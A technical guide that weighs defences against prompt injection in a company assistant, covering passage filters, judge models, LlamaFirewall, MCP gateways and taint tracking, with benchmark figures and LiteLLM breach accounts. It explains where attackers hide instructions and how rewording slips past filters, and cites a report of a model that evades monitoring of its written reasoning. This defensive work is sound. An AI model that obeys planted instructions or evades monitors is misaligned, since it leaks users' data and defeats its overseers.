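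### How products treat retrieved documents

"Send me the contract" is a normal request from an employee but suspicious in a web page. A product that receives employee input and web text in the same field has to apply one standard to both.

In 2025, Microsoft's Prompt Shields accepted the user's prompt and a list of documents in separate fields and returned a verdict on each. Google's Model Armor had one check for prompts and another for responses, so developers had to submit a passage as one or the other. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails let developers mark a passage as a source, but used the mark to check whether the source supported the answer. Cloudflare's AI Gateway checked prompts and responses and let the operator flag or block them. Vendors change these interfaces often, so a buyer should read the current documentation. A buyer can also submit the same sentence as a prompt and then as a document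 to see whether the results differ.

Cisco's guide lists validating user input and validating database input as separate tasks. It also says that databases should only let the application retrieve data, and should limit access by user. It advises developers to mark retrieved text as data, but says they can skip this if all the documents come from trusted sources, a condition few company wikis meet.

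None of this shows how well a product detects attacks. The detection rates that vendors publish in their documentation are claims about their own tests, so the company still has to measure the product on its own email.

### The gateway as a target

A gateway that holds the only credentials and reads all the traffic is an obvious target. The LiteLLM gateway stores keys for every AI provider a company uses, and ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports that it has 97 million downloads a month. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice and exploited at least two of its flaws.

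The first malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on March 24. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, confirms the theft of credentials in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) traces the attack to a compromised security scanner, Trivy. LiteLLM's build system didn't require a specific version of the scanner, and it let the scanner read the passwords for publishing releases.

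Forty minutes was enough time for attackers to steal data. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the security company Hudson Rock later linked a stolen 153 GB archive to 2,488 corporate domains.

A flaw in the code that checks a caller's key came to light in April. The code put the key into a database query as text, which allowed SQL injection. Attackers exploited the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure (The Hacker News, *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure*, 2026). According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), an attacker could read the gateway's database and perhaps change it. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, list affected versions going back to 1.81.16, which predates the March attack, so the flaw already existed when they assured customers that, as far as their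 investigation showed, nobody could attack the gateway without logging in.

The second exploited flaw was in a feature for previewing MCP servers. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that anyone with a valid key, however limited, could run commands on the gateway's machine. Researchers at Horizon3.ai showed that another flaw, in a web framework LiteLLM uses, could let attackers do this without a key. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed attacks in June, but no details are public. In October, Check Point announced two other serious flaws, both already fixed, and reported no attacks using them.

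On October 21, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. It stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes and in the ready-made Docker images for about two and a half hours. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if the application never loaded LiteLLM. Help Net Security reports that the attacker began testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials for access to AI models about four and a half hours after the theft.

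LiteLLM first said that the attacker had probably entered an internal gateway exposed to the internet and taken employees' tokens from its logs. On October 23, it published the results of its completed investigation, which it says establish the sequence of events with confidence. It also warned that parts of its early account were wrong or incomplete. That account is the source for the theft from the logs, so some details of the theft may be wrong.

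Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the March attack, but the October attack came through that image. LiteLLM had begun signing its images so that customers could verify them, but this precaution also failed because the malicious release went through the same signing process as genuine ones.

A company that installs only releases at least a week old would have missed both malicious versions, since each was gone within three hours. But a week is far too long to wait for a fix like the one in April, because attackers were exploiting that flaw within 36 hours. Routine updates can wait, but someone needs to review and install urgent security fixes the same day. LiteLLM (2026) plans to give customers the fixes for its most severe flaws privately before publishing them, because attackers can use a public patch to find the flaw.

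Allowing the gateway to connect only to a list of permitted destinations would also have helped. The malware in both attacks sent the data it stole to domains that looked like LiteLLM's own. A person reading a log might mistake these for legitimate, but a rule that permits only the exact addresses of the model providers would block them. The same rule would prevent attacks through one of the flaws that Check Point found, which let a user redirect the gateway's requests to another server and capture the provider's key. However, the rule protects only the machines it covers, and the malware also ran on build systems, where outgoing connections are harder to restrict.

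The company can also limit what an attacker gains from a break-in. It can run the tool gateway and the model gateway separately, each with only its own credentials, and make those credentials expire within hours where the provider allows it. LiteLLM offers one system to control models, agents and MCP tools, which makes it easier to apply the same permissions everywhere, but an attacker who breaks into that system could get the credentials for all three.

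## Filtering retrieved passages before the model reads them

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant to compare two suppliers, and one of the five retrieved passages comes from a web page containing a sentence addressed to AI assistants. A passage filter in the gateway between the retriever and the model should remove that sentence or the whole passage. The gateway first removes hidden parts of the page, then normalizes the characters, marks the remaining text as untrusted and scores it. Depending on the score, the gateway drops the passage, keeps it, or keeps it with restrictions.

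### Removing hidden page elements

Besides using white text and tiny fonts, a web page's author can hide a paragraph with styling or place it off-screen. Text can also be hidden in image descriptions (alt text) and in button labels meant for blind users' screen readers (ARIA labels). These features have legitimate uses, so ingestion programs often copy their text along with the rest. A sanitizer deletes the hidden elements and keeps the visible text.

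*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measured how much this helps. The study built 6,200 pages in the style of social media, covering five places to hide planted instructions, and had open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answer questions from them. The table shows how often the models followed the planted instructions. In the last column, the models also had to cite a source for every sentence.

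| Hiding place | No cleaning | Hidden elements removed | Characters normalized | Both, plus citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

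Removing hidden elements cut attack success by 60% to 67% for the first three hiding places, but had almost no effect on attacks hidden in ARIA labels or invisible characters. It added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second. Together with normalization, it reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. Some loss is unavoidable because the description of a wiki diagram may be the only text explaining what the diagram shows. The company could keep image descriptions in passages from approved wiki pages and remove them from passages retrieved from the open web.

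### Normalizing characters

Unicode includes invisible characters and many that look alike. An attacker can use them to hide words from a keyword filter. Normalization replaces variant characters with standard ones, and the gateway can strip the invisible ones at the same time. In Guo and Wei's test, this cut the success rate of attacks with invisible characters from 23.2% to 7.8%.

Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, got the opposite result. They built a similar benchmark from Reddit threads because Guo and Wei had not released their pages. Without normalization, the attack with invisible characters succeeded on only 1 of 109 pages, because the characters garbled the instruction for the model as well. With normalization, it succeeded on 35 of 109, because removing the characters made the instruction readable again.

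The two tests used different pages and mostly different models. Attacks start with a higher success rate against a model that can read garbled text well, which may be why Guo and Wei saw an improvement.

Normalization is still worth doing, because the company can't rely on the same characters to confuse its next model. But another check has to catch the instruction once normalization makes it readable. Stripping every invisible character would also damage some genuine text, since Persian and several Indian languages need some of them for correct spelling.

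In Ghadamyari and Habibi's test, attacks that used look-alike letters succeeded about as often after cleaning as before. Both studies used NFKC normalization, which treats the Latin "a" and its Cyrillic look-alike as different letters, so a filter needs a separate table of look-alikes to match them.

### Marking the text as untrusted

The simplest way to mark retrieved text as untrusted is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to follow instructions in it. In Ghadamyari and Habibi's test, this lowered the attack success rate from 30.9% to 27.9%, a small gain for almost no overhead.

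A stronger version, spotlighting, changes the retrieved text itself. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes it as adding delimiters or applying a simple transformation so that the model can distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted text. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem et al., 2026) labels text by origin when assembling the input and ranks the operator's instructions above anything retrieved. With a check on the user's question before this step and a check on the answer after it, attack success fell from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false-positive rate of 4.8% and a median delay of 61 milliseconds. These figures combine all three layers and include typed attacks as well as retrieved ones, so they don't show how much the labels achieved.

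Asking for citations is another way to tie an answer to its sources, but the two benchmarks give conflicting results on whether it stops attacks. Guo and Wei found that it prevented 78% of the attacks that used plain, visible instructions. Ghadamyari and Habibi found no benefit; attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time after cleaning alone and 13.6% after cleaning and a request for citations. The results probably differ because Guo and Wei regenerated any sentence that lacked a citation, while Ghadamyari and Habibi did not check the citations they asked for.

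Neither study checked whether the cited passages were trustworthy. An assistant can repeat a false bank account number from a forged page and still cite that page correctly.

Cleaning works best against text that a human reader can't see. In Ghadamyari and Habibi's test, it stopped every attack that used hidden page elements, but visible instructions still worked. About half of the attacks that got past all of Guo and Wei's defenses were visible instructions in the body of the page. No sanitizer can remove those without removing the page's content, so a separate check has to judge what the text says.

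### Scoring each passage

Ghadamyari and Habibi filtered retrieved passages with a decision model, which takes a text and some questions with fixed answers and returns a score for each answer. It is fast because it doesn't write any text. Their model, Kev-4B, has 4 billion parameters, and they used it without further training. They asked it whether the passage contains instructions for an AI, whether it is filler or designed to mislead, and whether it is relevant to the question. The filter used only the first two answers.

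The benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with a relevant page that contains an instruction in one of nine places. The instructions were harmless, such as adding a marker word or switching language, so that software could detect whether the model followed them. The retriever returned the page with the instruction for 986 questions, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, wrote the answers.

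The test also included harmless pages with instructions for human readers. The third column gives the false-positive rate on those pages. The last column gives the share of questions that got a responsive answer when no attack was present. The prompt included the warning sentence in every row.

| Defense | Attack success rate | False-positive rate | Responsive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sentence only | 27.9% | – | 87.3% |
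| Cleaning and citations | 13.6% | – | 85.6% |
| Kev alone, threshold 0.5 | 16.8% | 2.2% | 89.2% |
| Cleaning, citations and Kev, threshold 0.5 | 5.7% | 2.2% | 86.2% |
| Cleaning, citations and Kev, threshold 0.35 | 2.9% | 27.4% | 85.8% |
| Cleaning, citations and a 70B judging model | 0.4% | 18.3% | 86.6% |

Adding the Kev filter at a threshold of 0.5 stopped 86 of the 134 attacks that still succeeded after cleaning, but eight attacks that had previously failed now succeeded. Kev took 76 milliseconds per passage. The answers agreed with the top-voted human reply about as often as before, so the filter did not noticeably harm correctness.

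The 2.2% rate comes from 4 of 186 passages, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5.4%. The harmless pages came from only eight templates, so the real uncertainty is larger. They were also chosen to be difficult, so the rate on ordinary pages should be lower. But a company wiki contains many pages like them, such as an expenses page that tells the reader to fill in a form and send it to an address. At a threshold of 0.35, the filter would drop more than a quarter of such pages, which is far too many for a wiki.

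Kev detected attacks better from a page's HTML than from its extracted text, with an AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.87. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless passage, so random guessing would score 0.5. HTML shows that someone hid a sentence, but Ghadamyari and Habibi note that the HTML also covered more of the page. To use the HTML, the company has to keep the original with each passage or score the page during ingestion, before extraction discards it.

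Decision models vary a lot. Von, another released model, scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A third, Laya, dropped 19.9% of the harmless instruction pages. Adding it to cleaning and citations reduced the share of responsive answers to 73.7%.

### Paying for a judging model

A judging model is an ordinary language model that the gateway prompts to assess each passage. Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored above 0.99 on HTML. They cost about $0.15 per 1,000 passages, ten times as much as Kev, and took 1.15 and 0.65 seconds per passage, respectively. A judge with 8 billion parameters scored only 0.73 and still took 0.9 seconds, so a small judge is a poor compromise.

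Price hardly matters for the company assistant. At 50,000 passages a day, the 70B judge would cost about $7.40. Kev would use about 75 cents of computing time, provided other work used the graphics processor for the remaining 23 hours. Renting a processor around the clock at the researchers' rate of 72 cents an hour would cost $17 a day, more than the judge. Speed is a better reason to choose Kev. Scoring five passages one after another would take Kev about 0.4 seconds and the 70B judge almost six, though the gateway could send the judge all five at once.

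Between 95% and 99% of the judges' scores were exactly 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes almost nothing. The 70B judge also repeated the planted marker in 146 of its 1,529 replies about hostile pages. This shows that the attacker's text can shape the judge's output, though it doesn't prove that the judge obeyed it. Software should therefore accept only a valid score and discard everything else.

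The judge let through 0.4% of attacks, compared with 5.7% for Kev. Ghadamyari and Habibi understate this result when they conclude that a model that generates text is probably the wrong tool for filtering passages. The judge's 18.3% false-positive rate applies only to the difficult pages. When no attack was present, the judge dropped 22% of all passages, but few useful ones were lost, because 98% of those dropped were pages the researchers had planted to outrank the relevant one.

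The company could reasonably use both. A judge suits web pages from strangers, where losing a passage matters little but a successful attack could matter a lot. Kev at 0.5 suits the wiki, where instructions to employees are common.

### Detectors with other blind spots

A filter can also take the employee's question into account. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes one with half a billion parameters. It caught 99.4% of attacks at a 2.6% false-positive rate on the paper's own test set, but did badly on the planted passages from PoisonedRAG, which contain no instructions for it to detect.

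*MINE* (2026) proposes keeping the parts of each passage most relevant to the question and discarding the rest, without trying to detect attacks. This method needs no examples of attacks, so a new style of attack can't mislead it as it could a trained classifier. But it should be less effective when the planted instruction is on the same topic as the question. Attacks with this overlap made up 20% of those that survived all of Guo and Wei's defenses.

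Munirathinam tested the fixed-pattern rules in his open-source tool on three public benchmarks. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle ones that lacked such phrases. In another test, a detector that looks for changes in writing style scored perfectly on Munirathinam's synthetic examples, but missed all 30 documents containing attacks in a new set of 50 business documents. Combining it with his other detectors raised the detection rate on that set to 73%. Detection rates that vendors report on their own examples may be just as unreliable.

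Attackers can also adapt their text to a filter. Ghadamyari and Habibi had a 70B model rewrite the instructions on 200 hostile pages up to eight times, using Kev's score and the assistant's answer as feedback. Every page eventually scored below 0.35, but attack success fell from 6.5% with the original wording to 3.5%. The rewritten instructions no longer addressed an AI, and the small model obeyed them less often. This result is encouraging, but one open model limited to eight tries per page is a weak attacker.

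### Dropping, keeping or restricting

A single threshold forces the gateway to treat a slightly suspicious email like an obvious attack. Ghadamyari and Habibi's policy had a middle band. Kev dropped passages that scored above 0.5 for instructing an AI. It kept those between 0.35 and 0.5, but the model then had to answer under a prompt requesting citations. The prompt in the combined setup already requested citations, so the middle band changed nothing there, and the 5.7% result doesn't show whether restriction works.

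A stronger restriction is to disable the mail tool until the assistant finishes its answer. Doing this for every stranger's email would make the assistant much less useful, but doing it only for doubtful ones would limit it far less. This suits email better than dropping doubtful messages, because a missing message from a customer may do more harm than a strange sentence in a summary.

The policy also failed open, letting through any passage that had no score. For email and web pages, the company should treat a missing score as a doubtful one.

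### Filtering before or after the top results are chosen

Passages can also displace accurate ones without containing any instructions. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) studied this in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, using 1,000 questions with ten real web pages each. They added up to 20 AI-written pages per question, until two thirds of the pool was synthetic. In one experiment, the added pages were polished rewrites of the real ones. More than 80% of the ranker's top ten results were then synthetic, but answer accuracy barely changed from its initial level of about 68%. The rewrites were correct more often than the originals, 67% of the time against 52%.

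In Yu and colleagues' other experiment, the added pages contained plausible false details. These pages took 19% of the top ten places with BM25, a standard keyword ranker, and almost none with a ranker based on a language model. The answering model hardly ever cited them, and accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68% to 66%. The researchers suggested filtering pages before they enter the index but did not test this.

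Ghadamyari and Habibi tested where to place a filter. They took 200 questions with ten genuine pages each and added up to 20 misleading clickbait pages per question. BM25 ranked the pages, and an 8B model answered from the top ten. This time they used Kev's score for misleading text to choose which pages to drop. With no fake pages, accuracy was 84%.

| Filter | Fake share of what the model read, pool two-thirds fake | Accuracy, pool one-third fake | Accuracy, pool two-thirds fake |
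|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 44% | 28% |
| After choosing the top ten | 2.5% | 78% | 23% |
| Before choosing the top ten | 0.5% | 84% | 83% |

The filter recognized fake pages well whether it ran before or after the top ten pages were selected, but the order changed how many genuine pages reached the model. When two thirds of the 30 candidates were fake, the unfiltered top ten contained about nine fakes. Filtering after selection removed the fakes without replacing them, which left the model an average of 0.8 pages to answer from. Filtering first removed the fakes from all 30 candidates, so the ten genuine pages filled the top ten.

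When only a third of the pool was fake, about half of the top ten were genuine, and late filtering still gave 78% accuracy. So late filtering fails only when fakes dominate the results, which is when the company most needs a filter. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from no answer. An employee would much rather be told that the assistant found nothing than be given a false bank account, so 23% accuracy with a late filter may be less harmful than 28% without one.

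Early filtering required three checks for every page the model received. The company assistant could use the same ratio by retrieving 15 passages, checking them all and keeping the best five that pass. At 76 milliseconds per check, this would take about 1.1 seconds if the checks ran one after another. But the test had only 30 candidates per question, and the filter checked all of them. On the open web, an attacker could plant enough pages to fill the top 15 results.

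Checking passages at ingestion avoids the delay, because the filter scores each passage once instead of at every retrieval. Kev would take about 21 hours to score a million passages on one processor, at a cost of roughly $15. Checking at ingestion works for the wiki and email, but not for web pages that the assistant fetches while the employee waits. The company would also have to rescore every passage whenever it changes the filter.

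The damage from fake pages seems to depend on how well they rank and which model reads them, as well as on whether they are true. Fake pages sharply reduced accuracy in Ghadamyari and Habibi's tests but not in Yu and colleagues' earlier ones. Ghadamyari and Habibi attribute the difference to the earlier pages being factual rewrites. However, Yu and colleagues also tested false pages and lost only two points. BM25 ranked those false pages much lower, and a different model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the answers.

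The fakes in this second experiment also had an easily recognizable style, because one model wrote them all as clickbait. Of these fakes, 96% scored above 0.7 for misleading text, compared with 1.2% of genuine pages. A forged expenses policy in plain office prose would lack that style, so edit controls and RobustRAG's certified voting remain better defenses against such forgeries.

### LlamaFirewall

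The company can use an existing filter instead of assembling its own. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system that Meta uses in production. Only the first of the system's three components is a passage filter.

PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scans users' questions and retrieved text for explicit attempts to override a model's instructions. It comes in two sizes, 86 million and 22 million parameters, which take about 92 and 19 milliseconds per check on a data-center processor. Meta's first PromptGuard was designed to flag any attempt to redirect the model, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. PromptGuard 2 targets a narrower set of attacks and makes fewer mistakes.

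AlignmentCheck covers some of what PromptGuard no longer flags. It uses a larger language model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the employee's request, and stops the agent if they diverge. If the agent starts looking up contracts when the employee asked for a delivery date, AlignmentCheck should flag it. AlignmentCheck acts after the model has read the hostile text, so it is a backup for the passage filter.

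CodeShield scans code that the model writes for known security flaws. The company assistant writes no code and doesn't need it.

Meta's researchers applied the first two components to recorded runs of ten models on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks for agents that use tools.

| Protection | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
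| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

PromptGuard more than halved the attack success rate with almost no downside. AlignmentCheck reduced it further but was much slower. Using both, the agents failed about one in ten of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. The paper calls this drop modest, but employees would probably notice it.

The recorded attacks all followed one pattern, and the researchers say PromptGuard may do worse against others. They also counted an attack as stopped if either component flagged the run at any point, possibly after the harmful action. AlignmentCheck has a further weakness if it depends on the model's written reasoning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

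### A NeMo Guardrails proxy on security logs

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, can use a full language model for its checks. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos et al., 2026) tested it on an assistant for security analysts that reads log entries attackers may have written. NeMo Guardrails ran as a proxy that checked the input, passed it to the main model, then checked the response. All three steps used the same 14-billion-parameter model on one Apple desktop-class machine.

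The researchers put 200 hostile texts into realistic log entries and added 1,000 harmless log lines. The model alone recognized 25% of the hostile entries. Adding the proxy raised that share to 94.5%, and the proxy blocked only one harmless line. The median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds.

Most requests are harmless, so most go through all three calls in sequence, and each call has its own prompt to process and text to generate. A request blocked by the input check took only about half a second, which suggests that this check is faster than the rest. Using only the input check on retrieved passages might avoid most of the delay, though Koutidis and colleagues did not test this.

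Two ways to make the proxy faster were tested. Fixed rules that undo encodings and disguised characters caught all 50 attacks that used either technique, with no false alarms. These rules raised total recall to 95% but left the median delay unchanged, because harmless requests still went through every step. A 3-billion-parameter model that decided which requests needed the full proxy cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58%. For an assistant that can send email, the shorter delay doesn't seem worth the missed attacks.

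The results are also easier to achieve on logs than on email. Most of the hostile texts came from collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test chatbots, and these are easier to spot in a server log than a polite request to forward a file is in an email inbox. The 0.1% false-positive rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the proxy would block a customer.

### How well models resist without a filter

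Most of the filter tests used small or old models to write the answers. Weak models follow more planted instructions, so a filter has more attacks to prevent, but a larger model isn't necessarily safer. In Ghadamyari and Habibi's test, Llama-3.3-70B followed 57.4% of the attacks, twice the rate of the 8B model, perhaps because it is better at following instructions. Cleaning and citations reduced the 70B model's rate to 21.7%.

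Developers now train frontier models specifically to resist attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack OpenAI's other models so that the company can fix their weaknesses before release. OpenAI also says that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so a buyer can no longer learn much from a very good score on an old benchmark.

Some system cards report how well models resist prompt injection, and the results differ widely. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from the Gray Swan test. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The rates were higher for the less capable versions of GPT-5.6, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

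Anthropic chose to publish a table that it leads, but Gray Swan now publishes its own results. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control, though it also does private testing for AI developers. Two Google models did best in Gray Swan's December results, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Across 15 attacks, attempts succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases and Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.5%, with Claude models close behind. They succeeded against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%. The choice of model can therefore matter more than any filter described here.

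In a Gray Swan contest reported by Dziemian (2026), 464 people attempted more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once. The contest ended before the newest models appeared, but it was a much larger test than most filters have faced.

A buyer also has to check whether a reported attack success rate is for the model alone or for the model with the developer's safeguards. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A company that connects to the model through its own software may not get all the safeguards that produced the lower rate.

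OpenAI's cards have been harder to use for this purpose. VentureBeat reports that the GPT-5.5 card covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The GPT-5.6 card covers more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks typed into a chat but higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, the kind the company assistant mainly faces.

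A passage filter will prevent fewer attacks if the model already resists most of them, though Ghadamyari and Habibi did not test this case. The attacks that still fool a frontier model probably look more like ordinary text, so a filter may also catch a smaller share of them. But a filter that costs a few dollars a day doesn't have to stop many attacks to be worthwhile. Willison (2026), commenting on a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed, thinks that training has made injection much harder but points out that a more sophisticated attacker might get through. He still advises against deploying a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

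The filter matters most where the company uses a cheaper model to save money. If the assistant uses a frontier model for difficult questions and a cheap one to summarize email, the cheap model reads most of what strangers send.

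## Controlling which tools an agent sees and calls

Some hostile passages will get past any filter, so the company also has to limit what the assistant can do after reading one. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks this limit matters more than the filter. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by adding the missing permission check, but he argues that with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

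### Filter or constrain

David C is especially wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and of products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about checkers built on language models. Such a checker might refuse 99% of forbidden requests, but an attacker can look for the 1% it allows.

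The case for filters is that they can reduce task performance very little, as PromptGuard 2 did on AgentDojo, and that they cover harms action rules miss, such as a false bank account number in an answer. David C partly agrees, since he recommends marking untrusted data to make attacks harder.

So the dispute is mostly about which defense the company should rely on when the other fails. Nobody can recall a sent email, which favors fixed rules at the mail tool. But such rules can block a lot of legitimate work, depending on how the company writes them.

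### What an MCP gateway does

An MCP server provides a text description of each tool, including its name, what it does and its parameters. The agent's software puts these descriptions in the model's input so that the model can choose a tool. Without a gateway, each agent has to keep track of every server's address, credentials and changes (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *GATEWAYBENCH*).

An MCP gateway gives all agents a single address for reaching MCP servers. It collects the servers' tool lists and controls which tools each agent sees. It can hold the credentials so the agents don't need them, and it passes each call to the right server. If two servers offer a tool named "search", the gateway can add each server's name to its tool's name.

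The model reads the tool list, so a malicious server can hide an instruction for it in a tool's description, which can reach the model even if the agent never calls the tool. A filter on retrieved passages won't catch the instruction because the description doesn't come from the retriever.

The company can reduce this risk by showing the assistant only the tools it needs, such as search and mail. The gateway should also refuse calls to any other tool, since models sometimes call tools that aren't on their list. If a server changes the description of an approved tool, someone should read the new text before the gateway shows it to the model.

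### Full tool lists and tools found on request

Zheng and colleagues tested seven gateways. Four (AgentCore, Agentgateway, LiteLLM and Lunar MCPX) show the model every tool from the start. The other three (Enkrypt, Strata and Bifrost) give it a few tools for finding others, which it requests as needed.

The benchmark has 524 tasks, of which 74 use real tool servers. The other 450 simulate work in customer management, finance and travel. These are split equally between harmless tasks, tasks with an attack in the user's prompt, and tasks with an indirect attack, so the results for indirect attacks rest on 150 tasks. Software checks the final state of the simulated environment to determine whether the task or the attack succeeded. To imitate a large company, the researchers added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools from a pool of 11,118 real ones.

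The table gives the average for each type of gateway with GPT-5.4.

| Measure | Full list | Tools on request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Harmless tasks completed, 1,500 extra tools | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 44.2% | 44.7% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| Time per task | 20.8 s | 30.1 s |
| Time per task, 1,500 extra tools | 64.1 s | 38.7 s |
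| Tokens per turn, 1,500 extra tools | 233,300 | 12,600 |

The gap in indirect attacks comes almost entirely from malicious tools, which account for 102 of the 150 tasks. These attacks succeeded 53.9% of the time when the gateway provided the full tool list and about 31% when it provided tools on request. In the other 48 tasks, the hostile text was in content that the environment returned, and the success rates for the two types of gateway were within about three percentage points of each other. Judging from the averages, roughly a third of those attacks succeeded with either type.

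A poisoned wiki page or a hostile email is content of this second kind, so a gateway that loads tools on request does not protect the company assistant against poisoned documents.

Loading tools on request doesn't guarantee protection against malicious tools either. Attacks through such tools succeeded about 20% of the time with Bifrost, 33% with Strata and 41% with Enkrypt. Bifrost shortens tool descriptions unless the model requests the full text, and this kept some hostile instructions out of the model's input. Either type of gateway could shorten descriptions.

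A low attack success rate may also just mean the agent barely works. With GPT-5.1 and Enkrypt, only 11.3% of indirect attacks succeeded, but the agent completed just 23.3% of harmless tasks. It often skipped the steps for finding tools and called tools that did not exist.

The main results come from single runs with the gateways' default settings, which leave out restrictions that a careful administrator would add. With 150 attack tasks, chance alone could move one gateway's rate by about eight points in either direction. The gap between the two types is larger and appeared in all three agent setups, but the ranking of individual gateways is less certain. Newer models resist injection better than GPT-5.4, so the rates are probably too high for a current system. An assistant with five tools from vetted servers has little to gain from either design.

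### Following data to the mail tool

To stop a hostile email from causing a leak, the gateway needs a record of what the assistant read before it tried to send a message. Taint tracking provides this record. It labels data by origin or sensitivity and keeps the label attached as the data moves, so that rules can depend on it.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor called FORGE that does this. FORGE records every message, tool call and result as an event, and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before a tool call runs, FORGE checks the call and its history against rules written in Datalog, a language for querying databases. One set of rules works like this:

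- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries a secret.
- FORGE blocks action a if ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a).

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant to summarize a supplier's messages, and among them is a stranger's email containing an instruction to send out the contract. Everything the assistant writes after reading that email is tainted, and everything it writes after opening the contract also carries a secret. If it then tries to email an outside address, FORGE blocks the message because it is tainted, carries a secret, and is leaving the company, however the stranger worded the instruction. The assistant could still have replied to the stranger if it hadn't opened the contract, or sent the contract to the company's outside lawyers at the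 employee's request if it hadn't read the stranger's email.

The same rule blocks some legitimate work. When a supplier asks about the notice period in the contract, the assistant has to read an untrusted email and a sensitive file, then write to an outside address. This history matches the one in the attack, so FORGE blocks the reply.

The labels also spread quickly. Any part of a model's input may affect its output, so FORGE treats each model message as dependent on the whole conversation. After the assistant reads one stranger's email and one confidential file, it can't send external email until it starts a new conversation.

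### Clearance levels

A stricter rule, based on the Bell-LaPadula security model, assigns a clearance level to the assistant and to every recipient, regardless of what the assistant has read. Let c(x) be the clearance of x and ℓ(f) the level of file f. The assistant may read f only if c(assistant) ≥ ℓ(f), and may email recipient r only if c(r) ≥ c(assistant).

Suppose public documents have level 0, wiki pages level 1 and contracts level 2, and outsiders have clearance 0. An assistant with clearance 2 can read the contract but can't email any outsider, even to acknowledge a message. With clearance 0, it can email anyone but can't read the contract or the wiki. Either setting prevents the theft without taint tracking, but neither lets the assistant do its whole job. The company could run one assistant for outside mail and another for internal work, and have employees copy text between them.

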